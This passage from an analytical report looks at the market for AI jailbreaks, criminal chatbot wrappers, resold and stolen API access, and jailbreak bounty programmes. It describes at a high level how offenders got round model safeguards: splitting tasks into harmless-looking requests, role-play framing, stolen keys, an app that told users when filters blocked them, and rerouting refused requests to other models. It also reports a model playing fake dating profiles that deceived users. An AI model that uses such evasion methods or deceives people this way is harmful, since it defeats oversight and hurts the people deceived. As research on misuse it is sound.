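| 2026 | Wrapper on Grok | Kriminal $13 to $99 a month | ThreatDown identified the model but reported no test of quality |
| 2026 | Hosted uncensored model | Luciferus $35 to $75 a month | One answer, which nobody ran |
| 2026 | Chatbots and attack planners | MessiahGPT from $8 a month; APEX-AI $100 a month; GhostGPT $50 a week | Mostly advertisements |
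| 2026 | Ordinary models sold as "hacker AI" | $60 to $700 | Leaked code of one service showed a Mistral model |

The figure for jailbreak instructions comes from Group-IB, and the one for WormGPT 4 from the news report *Hacking as a Prompt*.

The table's WormGPT entries for 2023 and 2025 are different products that unrelated people sold under the same name, so the lower price in 2025 doesn't mean that WormGPT's price halved. Sellers charge by the week, the month, the message or the copy, so how their prices compare depends on how much the buyer uses the product. The table lists asking prices, including some for goods that never arrived.

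Even the asking prices are uncertain. Luciferus cost $35 to $75 a month on the forum and $22 to $47 on its own website, a difference that Sophos couldn't explain. Simonovich gives €60 to €100 a month as the price of the original WormGPT, while The Record attributes the same range to its successors. Kommersant reported prices of $60 to $700, and a day later CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) gave $20 to $50 for an ordinary subscription.

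Most of the products in the table are cheap enough for a beginner to try. Their prices can't show whether jailbreaks have become harder to find, because that would require following the same product over time or at least adjusting for changes in quality. The quality is mostly unknown, and where researchers measured it, they found no clear connection with price.

### Free models as a limit on price

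Anyone can avoid these sellers by downloading an uncensored model. In July 2026, ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, that were labeled as having no safeguards. Users had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. The number of new models per month rose from 75 in July 2025 to a peak of 822 in April 2026, then fell to 611 by June. About two-thirds of the 6,644 were less than a year old.

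*Consiglieres in the Shadow* had already found more than 11,000 uncensored models in 2025. Its count is higher because it traced models' lineage and training data, and so included models that weren't labeled as uncensored. One model had over 19 million installations.

ThreatDown's term for these, "malicious models", is misleading because people also use uncensored models for fiction, for security research, or because they dislike refusals. The download counts may also overstate the number of users, since one person or automated system can download the same model many times. Still, the counts show that such models are plentiful, and Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* likewise describes them as easy to find. Even wrappers can be free, such as KawaiiGPT, which criminals can get from the software-sharing site GitHub.

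Free uncensored models limit what a buyer will pay for a jailbreak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster could earn $200 a month using a jailbroken commercial model and $120 using an uncensored one, which costs $40 a month to run. The uncensored model leaves a profit of $80, so the fraudster would pay at most $120 a month for access to the jailbroken one. If uncensored models improve until the fraudster could earn $180 with one, that limit falls to $60.

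Lin and colleagues found that in 2023 OpenAI's older models wrote better malicious code and phishing material than the two uncensored open-weight models they tried. Kommersant reported that, by December 2026, Positive Technologies and ITMO estimated that open-weight models were achieving results comparable to closed ones on cyber tasks. If this is right, jailbreaks are already becoming much less valuable to hackers.

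People pay for criminal AI tools even though ThreatDown says the choice between GhostGPT at $50 a week and a free model is easy. The cost of hardware is probably one reason. Forum members quoted by Check Point Research thought a good system would cost at least $5,000. Renting is cheaper. The Claude guide that Maor describes put the rent for a machine that can run an uncensored version of GLM-5 at $3 an hour, so 20 hours a month would cost $60. That is within the price range of Luciferus, which requires no setup.

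Hosted services such as Luciferus and FreedomGPT sell convenient access to models without safeguards. FreedomGPT charged $10 for 100 messages to a model that anyone could download free, so its customers were paying for hosting and a web interface. Luciferus also offers to set up a private model and train it on the customer's data for a negotiated price. These sellers don't need a jailbreak, so a bounty can't put them out of business. They may even gain customers when a bounty leads to a jailbreak being fixed.

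Jailbreaking can also make a model less capable, which further lowers a jailbreak's value. Nikolić and colleagues measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Harmful answers are hard to grade, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then tried eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions. The jailbroken models generally gave worse answers than before the refusal training, and in the worst case accuracy fell by 92%. The loss varied greatly, even among jailbreaks that got models to answer about equally often.

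A jailbreak that made the commercial model a quarter less useful would cut the fraudster's possible earnings from $200 to $150. With the better uncensored model available, the fraudster would then pay no more than $10 a month for the jailbreak. A jailbreak that barely reduced the model's usefulness would still be worth $60.

If an AI company pays for any prompt that gets a forbidden answer, it may spend much of its reward money on jailbreaks whose answers are too poor to help a criminal. It would do better to check the quality of the answers and pay most for jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact.

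## Resold and stolen access

A jailbreak for a hosted model is useless without an account, and AI companies close the accounts of users they catch breaking the rules. So criminals need a supply of new accounts as well as working prompts. They buy the accounts in the same market as many people who don't want anything forbidden but can't get or afford the official product.

### Why people buy access unofficially

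AI companies sell access to their models in two main ways. A person can log in to a chatbot account, or a program can send requests through an application programming interface (API). Each API request includes a key, a secret string that identifies the customer to bill. Grey-market access means using a model through a resold, shared or stolen account or key, against the company's terms.

Some people buy resold or stolen access because they can't buy it directly where they live. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) lists China, Russia and Iran among the places where customers can't use OpenAI's API directly. Others want a lower price. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, summarises an investigation of resellers, mostly in China, who undercut official prices by exploiting free trials and companies' unprotected support chatbots, and sometimes by using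 stolen credit cards. Criminals also expect to lose accounts and don't want their names attached to their requests.

| Form of access | What the buyer gets | Main buyers | What happens when the AI company closes the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resold account | A login, often opened with false details | Bargain hunters, people in excluded countries, criminals | The buyer loses access and has to buy another |
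| Stolen key | The key, or use of it through the thief's server | People who want heavy use at someone else's expense, including criminals | The victim's service stops and the thief moves to another key |
| Shadow API | An address that accepts requests for a named model, with no disclosure of where they go | Researchers, developers, AI companies copying a rival's model | The seller switches accounts and the buyer may notice nothing |

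A shadow API may itself run on resold accounts or stolen keys, and its customers usually can't tell.

Selling accounts in bulk is an old business. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and whose customers included well-known extortionists. Microsoft says fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% after it seized the group's infrastructure. Those were general-purpose accounts, but the case suggests that action against a large supplier can make accounts scarcer.

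Software for sharing free access to AI services has spread quickly. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 public projects that turn free chatbots into APIs, 93% of them created in 2026. One project they mention used the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot to write code. Of the 62 AI services whose terms they could check, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved, such as automated use or account sharing.

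### What shadow APIs deliver

Zhang and colleagues looked for shadow APIs in papers from two 2024 AI conferences. They identified 92 projects whose published code called a commercial language model, and 21 of these sent requests to a shadow API. They then searched other public code for the same addresses and found 17 services in total, used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China. The results show that many researchers use these services, but not what share of customers they make up, because the search began with research papers.

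Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the services had closed by the time the study was written up.

The researchers then tested three popular services between September and December 2025. They bought access to eight models from each service, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one service). They sent the same questions to each endpoint and to the model's official API.

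Accuracy varied widely. One service was on average only 2.64 percentage points less accurate than the official APIs on mathematics and science questions. Another, which claimed to be supplying Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40 points lower than the official version on a mathematics test. On medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82%, while all three shadow versions scored about 37%. Anyone using one of these for medical information would have had a much worse model than they paid for.

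The researchers fingerprinted each endpoint to find out which model it was really using. They sent it a set of chosen questions, compared the answers with stored profiles of known models, and picked the closest match. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but much less closely than the official API did.

A mismatch is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it. When the researchers tested the method on six endpoints they had built themselves, it wrongly flagged a genuine model in 3% of trials and missed a substituted one in 5%. At that false-positive rate, chance would explain less than one of the 11 failures. But the test endpoints served genuine models unaltered, whereas a real reseller may add hidden instructions or change settings, which could alter a genuine model's fingerprint.

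Some of the matches are also hard to believe. One service sold GPT-5-mini and matched GPT-5, a larger model that costs more to run, and a seller has little reason to give customers more than they paid for. Two services sold GPT-5 and matched a small open-weight model, GLM-4-9B, but scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a small model should have done far worse. The endpoints were more likely running something else that the method couldn't identify. The evidence is more convincing when the match was a plausible cheap substitute and accuracy also fell sharply, as with a service that sold DeepSeek's reasoning model and apparently supplied the ordinary one.

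A fingerprint match doesn't guarantee good service either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, but its score on the medical questions fell by about 47 points. The researchers suspect the sellers had reduced or switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money. The three services had such similar scores that they may have shared a supplier or a software fault, but the data aren't enough to establish the cause.

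The test most relevant to safety measured how the endpoints responded to known jailbreaks. The researchers used four jailbreaks with two standard sets of harmful requests, and had another model score how harmful each answer was from 0 to 1. With one jailbreak, both the official GPT-5-mini and a shadow version almost always refused or gave useless answers. The shadow version scored 0.04 on the first set and 0.05 on the second, against 0.02 and 0.01 for the official model. Where the differences were larger, the official model gave the more harmful answers. With a different jailbreak, for example, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the shadow versions about 0.67.

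There is therefore little sign that these three services sold weaker safeguards. The lower scores may mean only that a worse model gives worse help with crimes, as it does with medicine. A criminal who pays for a leading model and secretly gets a cheaper one gets less help than expected. But the unreliability also harms defenders, because a researcher who tests a jailbreak through a shadow API may report a weakness the official model doesn't have, or miss one it does have.

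### A newer audit

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resale services offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They chose services with English websites that accepted cards or PayPal, so their sample probably leaves out the least reputable sellers. Nine of the 20 gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, almost always for the worse. A single test can't show that a service will stay the same. When the researchers repeated theirs 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine still failed, three passed, and two others had begun to fail.

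Seven of the ten services that undercut the official price failed at first, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more, although a difference this large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had found no link between price and accuracy, but their 24 endpoints came from only three sellers. The newer result is therefore probably a better guide, and a low price is a mild warning sign.

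Sellers can also mix models to avoid detection. Wu and colleagues simulated a service that secretly answered a quarter of requests for GPT-6 Astra with a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna. Their test detected the substitution 4% of the time. When half the answers came from the cheaper model, about a fifth of the simulated services still passed. Audits like these probably miss some cheating, and they may also wrongly flag services that use the right model with different instructions.

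### Stolen keys and the Storm-2139 case

The best-documented sale of stolen AI access led to Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' keys to make images its rules prohibit. The keys belonged to several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft didn't know exactly how the group had obtained all of them, though it later said that members had collected exposed credentials from public sources. Programmers sometimes publish keys by accident when they share code.

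Users typed requests into the group's simple app, which sent them to the group's server. The server attached a paying customer's stolen key and passed each request to Microsoft's image generator as if that customer had sent it. The app also tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting requests to make them safer, and told users when a filter had blocked one. According to Microsoft, this feedback helped the group work out how to get round the filters. Buyers needed no technical skill to use the stolen access or get past the safeguards.

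Microsoft says the group made thousands of harmful images. But three of the seven users Microsoft sued didn't appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. Even in a service built to evade safeguards, some customers may have wanted only free access.

Microsoft stopped the use of these keys by cancelling and replacing them, and says the abuse would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024. A federal judge also let it seize a website the group relied on, in an order made public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft reports that members then began blaming one another, some in emails to its lawyers. One sender claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users, but nobody has confirmed this, and the sender may have wanted to shift the blame.

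Microsoft presents these quarrels as evidence of deterrence. They show that members were frightened, but not that they stopped. Microsoft's complaint said the defendants would probably start again if they got more keys. The company's later summary of its cases mentions no arrest or judgment in this one, although it reports arrests or prison sentences in some others.

Security companies call the theft of access to language models "LLMjacking", and Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* uses the term for the Storm-2139 case. Most measurements of the problem count attempts. The security company Aviatrix describes campaigns in late 2025 and early 2026 that made more than 80,000 connections to look for misconfigured servers that would give free access to commercial models. The figure shows systematic searching, but not how many servers the attackers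 found or what they did with them.

Zenity Labs left decoy AI servers open to the internet and, between March and May 2026, caught three separate operators running their own tools on them. Two were using automated systems for breaking into computers. The third ran a coding agent with instructions meant to suppress its refusals. These cases confirm that some people take other people's computing power specifically for hacking, but three are too few to show how common this is.

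Criminals have good reason to steal access to commercial models instead of subscribing to a criminal chatbot. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* notes that such chatbots are much less capable than the best commercial models. Agents that work for hours also use a lot of computing power, so a stolen key can save a criminal far more than a chatbot subscription costs.

Thieves can also collect many keys at once by attacking the software that handles them. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular program for connecting to many AI services, were released in March 2026 and stole users' credentials. Willison argues that AI companies should let customers set a strict spending limit on each key. This would cap how much a thief could use or resell, though it wouldn't prevent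 theft.

### Proxy networks and copied models

Some of the largest alleged buyers of resold access are other AI companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude to train their own models. Training one model on another's answers, called distillation, is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the three companies reached the model through resellers and fraudulent accounts.

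| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all, which averaged roughly 690 exchanges each. A busy programmer could send that many requests, so few of the accounts would have stood out by volume. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says repetitive requests across many coordinated accounts distinguish such campaigns from normal use. It attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, technical records of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

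Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses, and it also uses the accusation to argue for export controls on chips. Fortune (2026) reports the accusation alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. That history makes the complaint look less principled, but it doesn't cast doubt on the existence of the proxy networks. How much the developers gained is much less certain. Anthropic says their progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much those exchanges improved the developers' models.

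Anthropic also warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If a developer releases such a model openly, it could increase misuse more, and for longer, than selling accounts to criminals would, because nobody can withdraw the model.

### How intermediaries weaken safeguards

Resold access most weakens the safeguards that depend on knowing who the user is or seeing a pattern over time. The model can still refuse a request, and classifiers still check each request and answer, whoever the user is.

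According to Microsoft's complaint, software checks each customer's use of its AI service for harmful content and suspicious patterns, employees may review what it flags, and Microsoft then emails the customer a warning. If the customer's key was stolen, the warning goes to the victim. This may help expose the theft, but it doesn't identify the offender, who can move to another key.

A large pool of accounts hides patterns even better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company investigates any account that sends three suspicious requests in a month. A criminal who sends 2,000 such requests from one account will soon be caught, but if a reseller spreads them evenly over 20,000 accounts, only one account in ten sends one, and the company investigates none of them. Closing some of the accounts barely affects the criminal, because the reseller replaces them. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*,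 an entry in a public catalogue of attacks involving AI, likewise warns that mixed traffic makes malicious activity hard to detect.

Identity checks and regional bans both fail because the company checks the person who opens the account, but someone else uses it. Cheap accounts also make jailbreaks cheaper to develop. Forum members told Check Point Research that they were losing the accounts they used for testing, and a reliable supply of replacements would largely solve that problem.

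Some resellers may police their customers a little. In both rounds of the newer audit, one service disabled Wu and colleagues' keys, three in total, after the model had refused a request on safety grounds. The researchers don't know why. The operator may have been protecting its own accounts from closure. If so, an AI company's threat to ban resellers would still have some effect on their customers. A reseller's records could also help investigators. Microsoft alleges that Storm-2139's server logged users' requests and saved the images they made.

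Those records put honest customers at risk. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that an intermediary of this kind must handle the full text of every request and answer, so its operator can copy private documents, code or passwords. SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy* says that unauthorised resellers log everything and that the data is used for fraud and distillation. SOCRadar sells security services, and its claim that resellers swap models in "nearly half of calls" looks like a misreading of Zhang and colleagues' result, which concerned endpoints rather than calls. Even so, customers cannot check what a reseller keeps, so they should assume it keeps everything.

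The danger is greater for people who use agents, because the intermediary can change the instructions an agent carries out on its owner's computer. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid intermediaries and 400 free ones. One paid service and eight free ones inserted malicious code, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. Eighteen of the 428 services misused credentials that passed through them.

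Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers from their resellers. The two results are compatible, because if about 2% of services are malicious, a sample of 20 will contain none roughly two-thirds of the time. They also used simple requests that contained no passwords to steal, so a careful attacker would have had no reason to act.

### Do tighter controls create the demand?

One objection to regional bans and strict identity checks is that they create this market. People who can't buy from OpenAI or Anthropic will buy from a reseller, where the company can't identify them and they may get a worse model and lose private data. The location of the researchers in Zhang and colleagues' study supports this objection. Anthropic's response to distillation could add to the problem. It tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the programmes resellers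 had exploited most, and honest users who can't pass the checks may now turn to the same resellers.

Restrictions can't explain the whole market, though. Hou and colleagues found that the free chatbots people most often turned into APIs included DeepSeek and Qwen, which Chinese companies offer in China. The services Zhang and colleagues tested also sold DeepSeek models. Customers for these models probably wanted low prices or the convenience of one supplier for many models, and lifting the American companies' bans wouldn't remove that demand. Criminals and companies that want to copy a model would also still need to hide what they were doing.

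The best argument for easier official access is that resellers' honest customers make the dishonest ones harder to detect. The network Anthropic described was hard to detect partly because it mixed distillation with ordinary requests. If more honest users could buy directly, resellers would lose income, and their remaining traffic would be smaller and more suspicious. Zhang and colleagues suggest cheaper access for academics, and partnerships in which a co-author in a permitted country runs the tests. They also want AI companies to offer a simple way to check whether a service supplies the model it advertises. Such a check would protect honest buyers but also help criminals avoid being cheated, so cheaper official access seems the safer first step.

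## Misuse recorded by AI companies and police

Public records link very few crimes to purchased jailbreaks or exploits. In several recent cases, offenders accessed AI models through resellers or with stolen keys, but investigators did not report that the offender had bought a jailbreak in any of the cases described here. Many offenders disguised their requests or asked for things that the safeguards weren't designed to block.

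### What the companies recorded

The fullest recent account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so they don't represent ordinary misuse. Apart from one distillation campaign, none of them involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds cases involving Google's model Gemini and cases from the company's investigations of break-ins.

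The last two rows of the table come from Google and the others from Anthropic. "None" means that the company describes no purchase, not that it has ruled one out.

| Offender | Way past the safeguards | Result | Purchase described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian spies, apparently the group known as Midnight Blizzard | Not described | Operations against more than 20 organisations; theft of over 300,000 national identity records | None |
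| Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates | Not described | Operations against about 50 organisations; theft of students' and citizens' data | None |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Not described | Theft of over a terabyte of data from one company alone | None; they stole AI keys from victims |
| French-speaking political hacker | Not described | Break-ins at 14 or more of 42 targets | None; the hacker stole AI keys |
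| Iranian malware developer | Split the work into harmless-looking requests | Surveillance tools, built and tested | None; the developer used free accounts |
| Weapons developers in Yemen | Hid the purpose and split the work | Test of a guided rocket, which apparently failed | None |
| Dating-app studio in China | Gave instructions that looked like ordinary role play | Conversations between fake profiles and at least 25,000 people | Access from resellers |
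| Developers of a platform for virologists | Sent refused requests to another company's model | Continued work on risky virus research | Access from resellers |
| Poxvirus researcher | Didn't need one | A grant application | Access from a reseller |
| Hackers linked to China | Posed as security experts | Research into flaws in routers and other devices | None |
| Criminals planning a mass attack | Unknown; Google doesn't think they used Gemini | A working zero-day, which Google found, perhaps in time to prevent its use | None |

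### What offenders paid for

The dating apps show the clearest link between a purchase and a harm. The studio ran more than 20 apps and advertised them as fully human, but Claude played about three-quarters of the profiles and sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks of April 2026. Customers paid to keep talking, though Anthropic doesn't estimate how much they lost. The studio relied on resellers to rotate accounts and get around Anthropic's ban on customers in China. The studio doesn't seem to have needed a jailbreak, because Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which customers disclosed serious illness.

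Two of Anthropic's five biology cases also involved resellers. In one, developers used resold accounts to build a platform for life scientists. The accounts didn't bypass Anthropic's classifiers, which blocked a request for help with a grant application to study mutations that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The developers later changed the platform to send such requests to more permissive models. In the other case, more than a dozen customers shared a single resold account, and one of them had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the project aimed to weaken the virus. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in either case meant harm.

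Anthropic says that attackers buy stolen keys from brokers, but the hackers it describes in detail stole theirs themselves. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The political hacker wrote a program to find keys that developers had exposed by accident, then used them for a month-long campaign. One of the Chinese groups that Google tracks used publicly available software, some commercial and some free, to pool its accounts. Shutting down resellers would therefore inconvenience skilled hackers less than it would a business such as the dating-app studio.

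AI may also reduce the need to buy exploits. The Chinese-speaking hackers had Claude search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, and one automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Google is highly confident that the criminals in the last row of the table also used AI to find their zero-day and turn it into an exploit. According to Check Point Research, the developer of VoidLink, the malware framework mentioned earlier, bought the paid tier of an ordinary coding tool from ByteDance.

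One of the hackers in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the hacker had also broken into and extorted. Ozment had warned that a finder could take a reward and still sell the flaw to criminals. If the hacker's claim is true, the problem here is similar, because the companies paid bounties to a criminal without ending the crimes.

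Europol, the EU's police agency, comes closest to describing a working market. In *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), it calls the dark web an important hub for malicious language models and says, based on industry intelligence, that fraudsters frequently rely on "public, jailbroken" models. But it doesn't say whether the fraudsters paid for the jailbreaks, many of which are free.

### Arrests and closures

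In February 2025, a Europol-led operation resulted in 24 arrests, according to SC Media. The suspects were accused of distributing AI-generated images of child abuse, not of selling jailbreaks. People who make such images may not need to buy a jailbreak because, according to a separate Europol note, further training can weaken a base model's safeguards.

More is known about what happens when a supplier loses its accounts. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virology platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its traffic. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform on consumer subscriptions under new names. Anthropic also says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used by Alibaba, the company quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. No one has shown that Storm-2139's members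 stopped after Microsoft sued them, and the WormGPT name remained in use after the original product ended.

Criminal markets in general recover similarly. Police shut down Archetyp, a drug market with more than 600,000 users, in June 2025, and two other large markets closed soon afterwards. According to Europol, a new market, BlackOps, opened in July with 41,942 listings and had 63,979 by the end of November. Jailbreak sellers should find it even easier to start again because they have no goods to store or ship.

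Closures still harm criminals. Europol says markets now close sooner, which leaves their users divided and distrustful. This should hurt the trade in jailbreaks more than the trade in drugs, because buyers of jailbreaks already find it hard to tell whether a product works. When researchers at Cisco Talos tried to buy FraudGPT, the seller gave them a login that failed, then asked them to pay cryptocurrency to get past the login page. Other would-be customers told them of similar treatment. A buyer whose usual supplier has disappeared is more likely to end up with a seller like this.

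### The missing comparison

A threat report can show that a criminal used AI, but not that the crime would have failed without it. Suppose 30 fraudsters each buy a jailbreak and use it to defraud someone. If 25 of them would have succeeded anyway with a free model or a hand-written message, the jailbreak caused only five of the frauds, but a company that caught all 30 fraudsters could truthfully report 30 crimes involving a jailbreak.

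Anthropic tries to judge uplift from an operation's speed, scale and depth. It says lone hackers now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year ago. This is plausible, given that in one of the ShinyHunters cases, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. But Anthropic also says the attacks used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and phishing, so AI probably let these hackers attack more victims faster, rather than making the attacks possible.

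In other cases AI seems to have contributed less. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes offenders who added AI to their existing methods. One was a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. A Russian influence campaign in Latin America used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre, but *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that employees seem to have written much of what the centre published, apparently without knowing whom they worked for.

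Even a reliable estimate of how much AI helped an offender wouldn't show how much buying a jailbreak helped. The ShinyHunters affiliates may have gained a great deal from Claude, but there is no sign that they paid for a way around its safeguards. To measure the effect of a paid jailbreak, we would need to know what the same offender could have done with the free alternatives.

Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian developer's openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the developer broke the work into smaller pieces. Anthropic blocked many requests from the weapons developers in Yemen, who also built simulation software that works without Claude. These offenders found free ways around at least some of the safeguards, so a jailbreak might have saved them time but wouldn't have been essential.

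A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals presumably had more reason to want a jailbreak. Anthropic's classifiers robustly block this kind of work on its stronger models, and the researcher spent several weeks exchanging thousands of messages with two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that they provided mainly clerical help. The researcher may never have looked for a jailbreak, but the case is weak evidence that jailbreaks that can beat these classifiers aren't easy to buy.

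### What a controlled trial can add

Unlike case reports, a randomised trial can compare people who use AI with people who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models available in mid-2025 or with only the internet. The participants attempted five tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

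AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but that difference could also have been due to chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

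So few people finished that the main result is very uncertain. By a rough calculation, it is consistent with AI having nearly doubled the completion rate. The result is evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists, but models have improved a great deal since then.

The trial also can't show what a jailbreak would add, because Hong and colleagues had only two groups. Measuring that would take at least three: one with the internet alone, one with a model and its usual safeguards, and one with the same model after a jailbreak. Results from a laboratory can't be applied directly to fraud or hacking either, because a model can do much of that work itself and a beginner doesn't need manual skill.

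The closest thing to a trial of criminal products for fraud is a test by Lin and colleagues, in which participants spotted phishing emails from criminal chatbots more often than older phishing emails. That result counts against uplift, but the test used models from 2023. A useful new trial would randomly assign beginners a guarded model, a bought wrapper or a free uncensored model, then have them try to break into a harmless practice network.

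### Why purchases might not show

The lack of documented jailbreak purchases may mean that these purchases rarely lead to serious crime, or that investigators can't see them. A resold account leaves traces, such as an internet address shared with hundreds of other accounts, but a bought prompt looks the same to an AI company as one the offender wrote. The buyer pays outside the AI company's service, often in cryptocurrency, and the police can prosecute a fraud without learning where the fraudster got the prompt.

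Wrappers also hide their customers from AI companies. Google found that Xanthorox, which was presented as an independent model, used jailbroken commercial ones. A company that discovers a wrapper on its systems can close the seller's account, but it may not be able to tell which buyer sent which requests or what the buyers did with the answers. If a buyer runs an uncensored model on a private computer, no AI company sees the requests or the answers.

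The records also leave out the offenders whose methods best avoided detection. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the data wouldn't include a jailbreak that avoided both. Anthropic's case studies favour new and serious misuse, so they would be unlikely to include a beginner caught using a $30 prompt to write a few scam emails.

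Poor visibility probably explains more of the lack of evidence of commercial jailbreaks in petty fraud and harassment than in serious hacking. Anthropic investigated the hackers closely enough to learn where they got their keys and which tools they used, so it might well have noticed if they had depended on a commercial jailbreak. Petty offenders are the most likely customers for wrappers and packs of prompts, but few of their crimes are big enough to justify such an investigation.

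AI companies could find out more at little cost by buying the prompts and wrappers on sale, searching their records for the same text, and publishing how many of the accounts they had banned for serious misuse had used it. These searches would miss some reworded prompts and all use of uncensored models. But hardly any matches in a thorough search would be much better evidence that the trade does little harm than the present lack of reported cases.

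## Bounties and contests for jailbreaks

Paid programmes are closer to experiments than crime records are, because the company chooses which model people attack, which forbidden questions they must get it to answer and how much it pays for success, and it can watch every attempt. Paying for jailbreaks is fairly new. In Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said that many developers' bounty programmes had excluded jailbreaks. Two years later, Anthropic and OpenAI each offer $45,000 or more for a good jailbreak. Some models have become much harder to jailbreak in that time, though the classifiers that testers were attacking probably contributed more to this than the bounties did.

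### How a bounty works

Anthropic runs its biology programme through HackerOne and described it in a February 2026 risk report. Approved testers sign a confidentiality agreement and get free access to a copy of the model. They may use it only to try to get answers to eight harmful biology questions that the classifiers would normally block. An automated grader judges how informative the answers are, so getting the model to stop refusing isn't enough. A new universal jailbreak earns up to $45,000, and narrower ones earn less. Anthropic monitors the attempts and can train on them, so even testers who win nothing show the company what attackers might try.

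How and when Anthropic fixes a jailbreak depends on whether the technique is public, how well it works, and how much a fix would burden the company and its legitimate users. Before making a major change to its classifiers, Anthropic generally runs a separate bounty on the new version. The bounty may catch variations on an old jailbreak that retesting the original prompt would miss.

OpenAI's test was harder in one respect, because a jailbreak that set off the company's moderation didn't count. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt to get answers to all five questions from a new chat. OpenAI (2026) has since made this a permanent private programme. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a confidentiality agreement. The company also runs separate safety and security bounties.

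Fixed questions make submissions easy to compare. But a company could end up protecting its model against those questions better than against the rest of the subject, and a bounty that always used the same questions wouldn't reveal this.

Another programme, 0DIN, takes reports on many companies' models. According to *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026), it accepts jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaks of training data, and pays according to severity and impact. It keeps a catalogue of techniques that have worked and tries them all on each new model.

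### What the programmes have found

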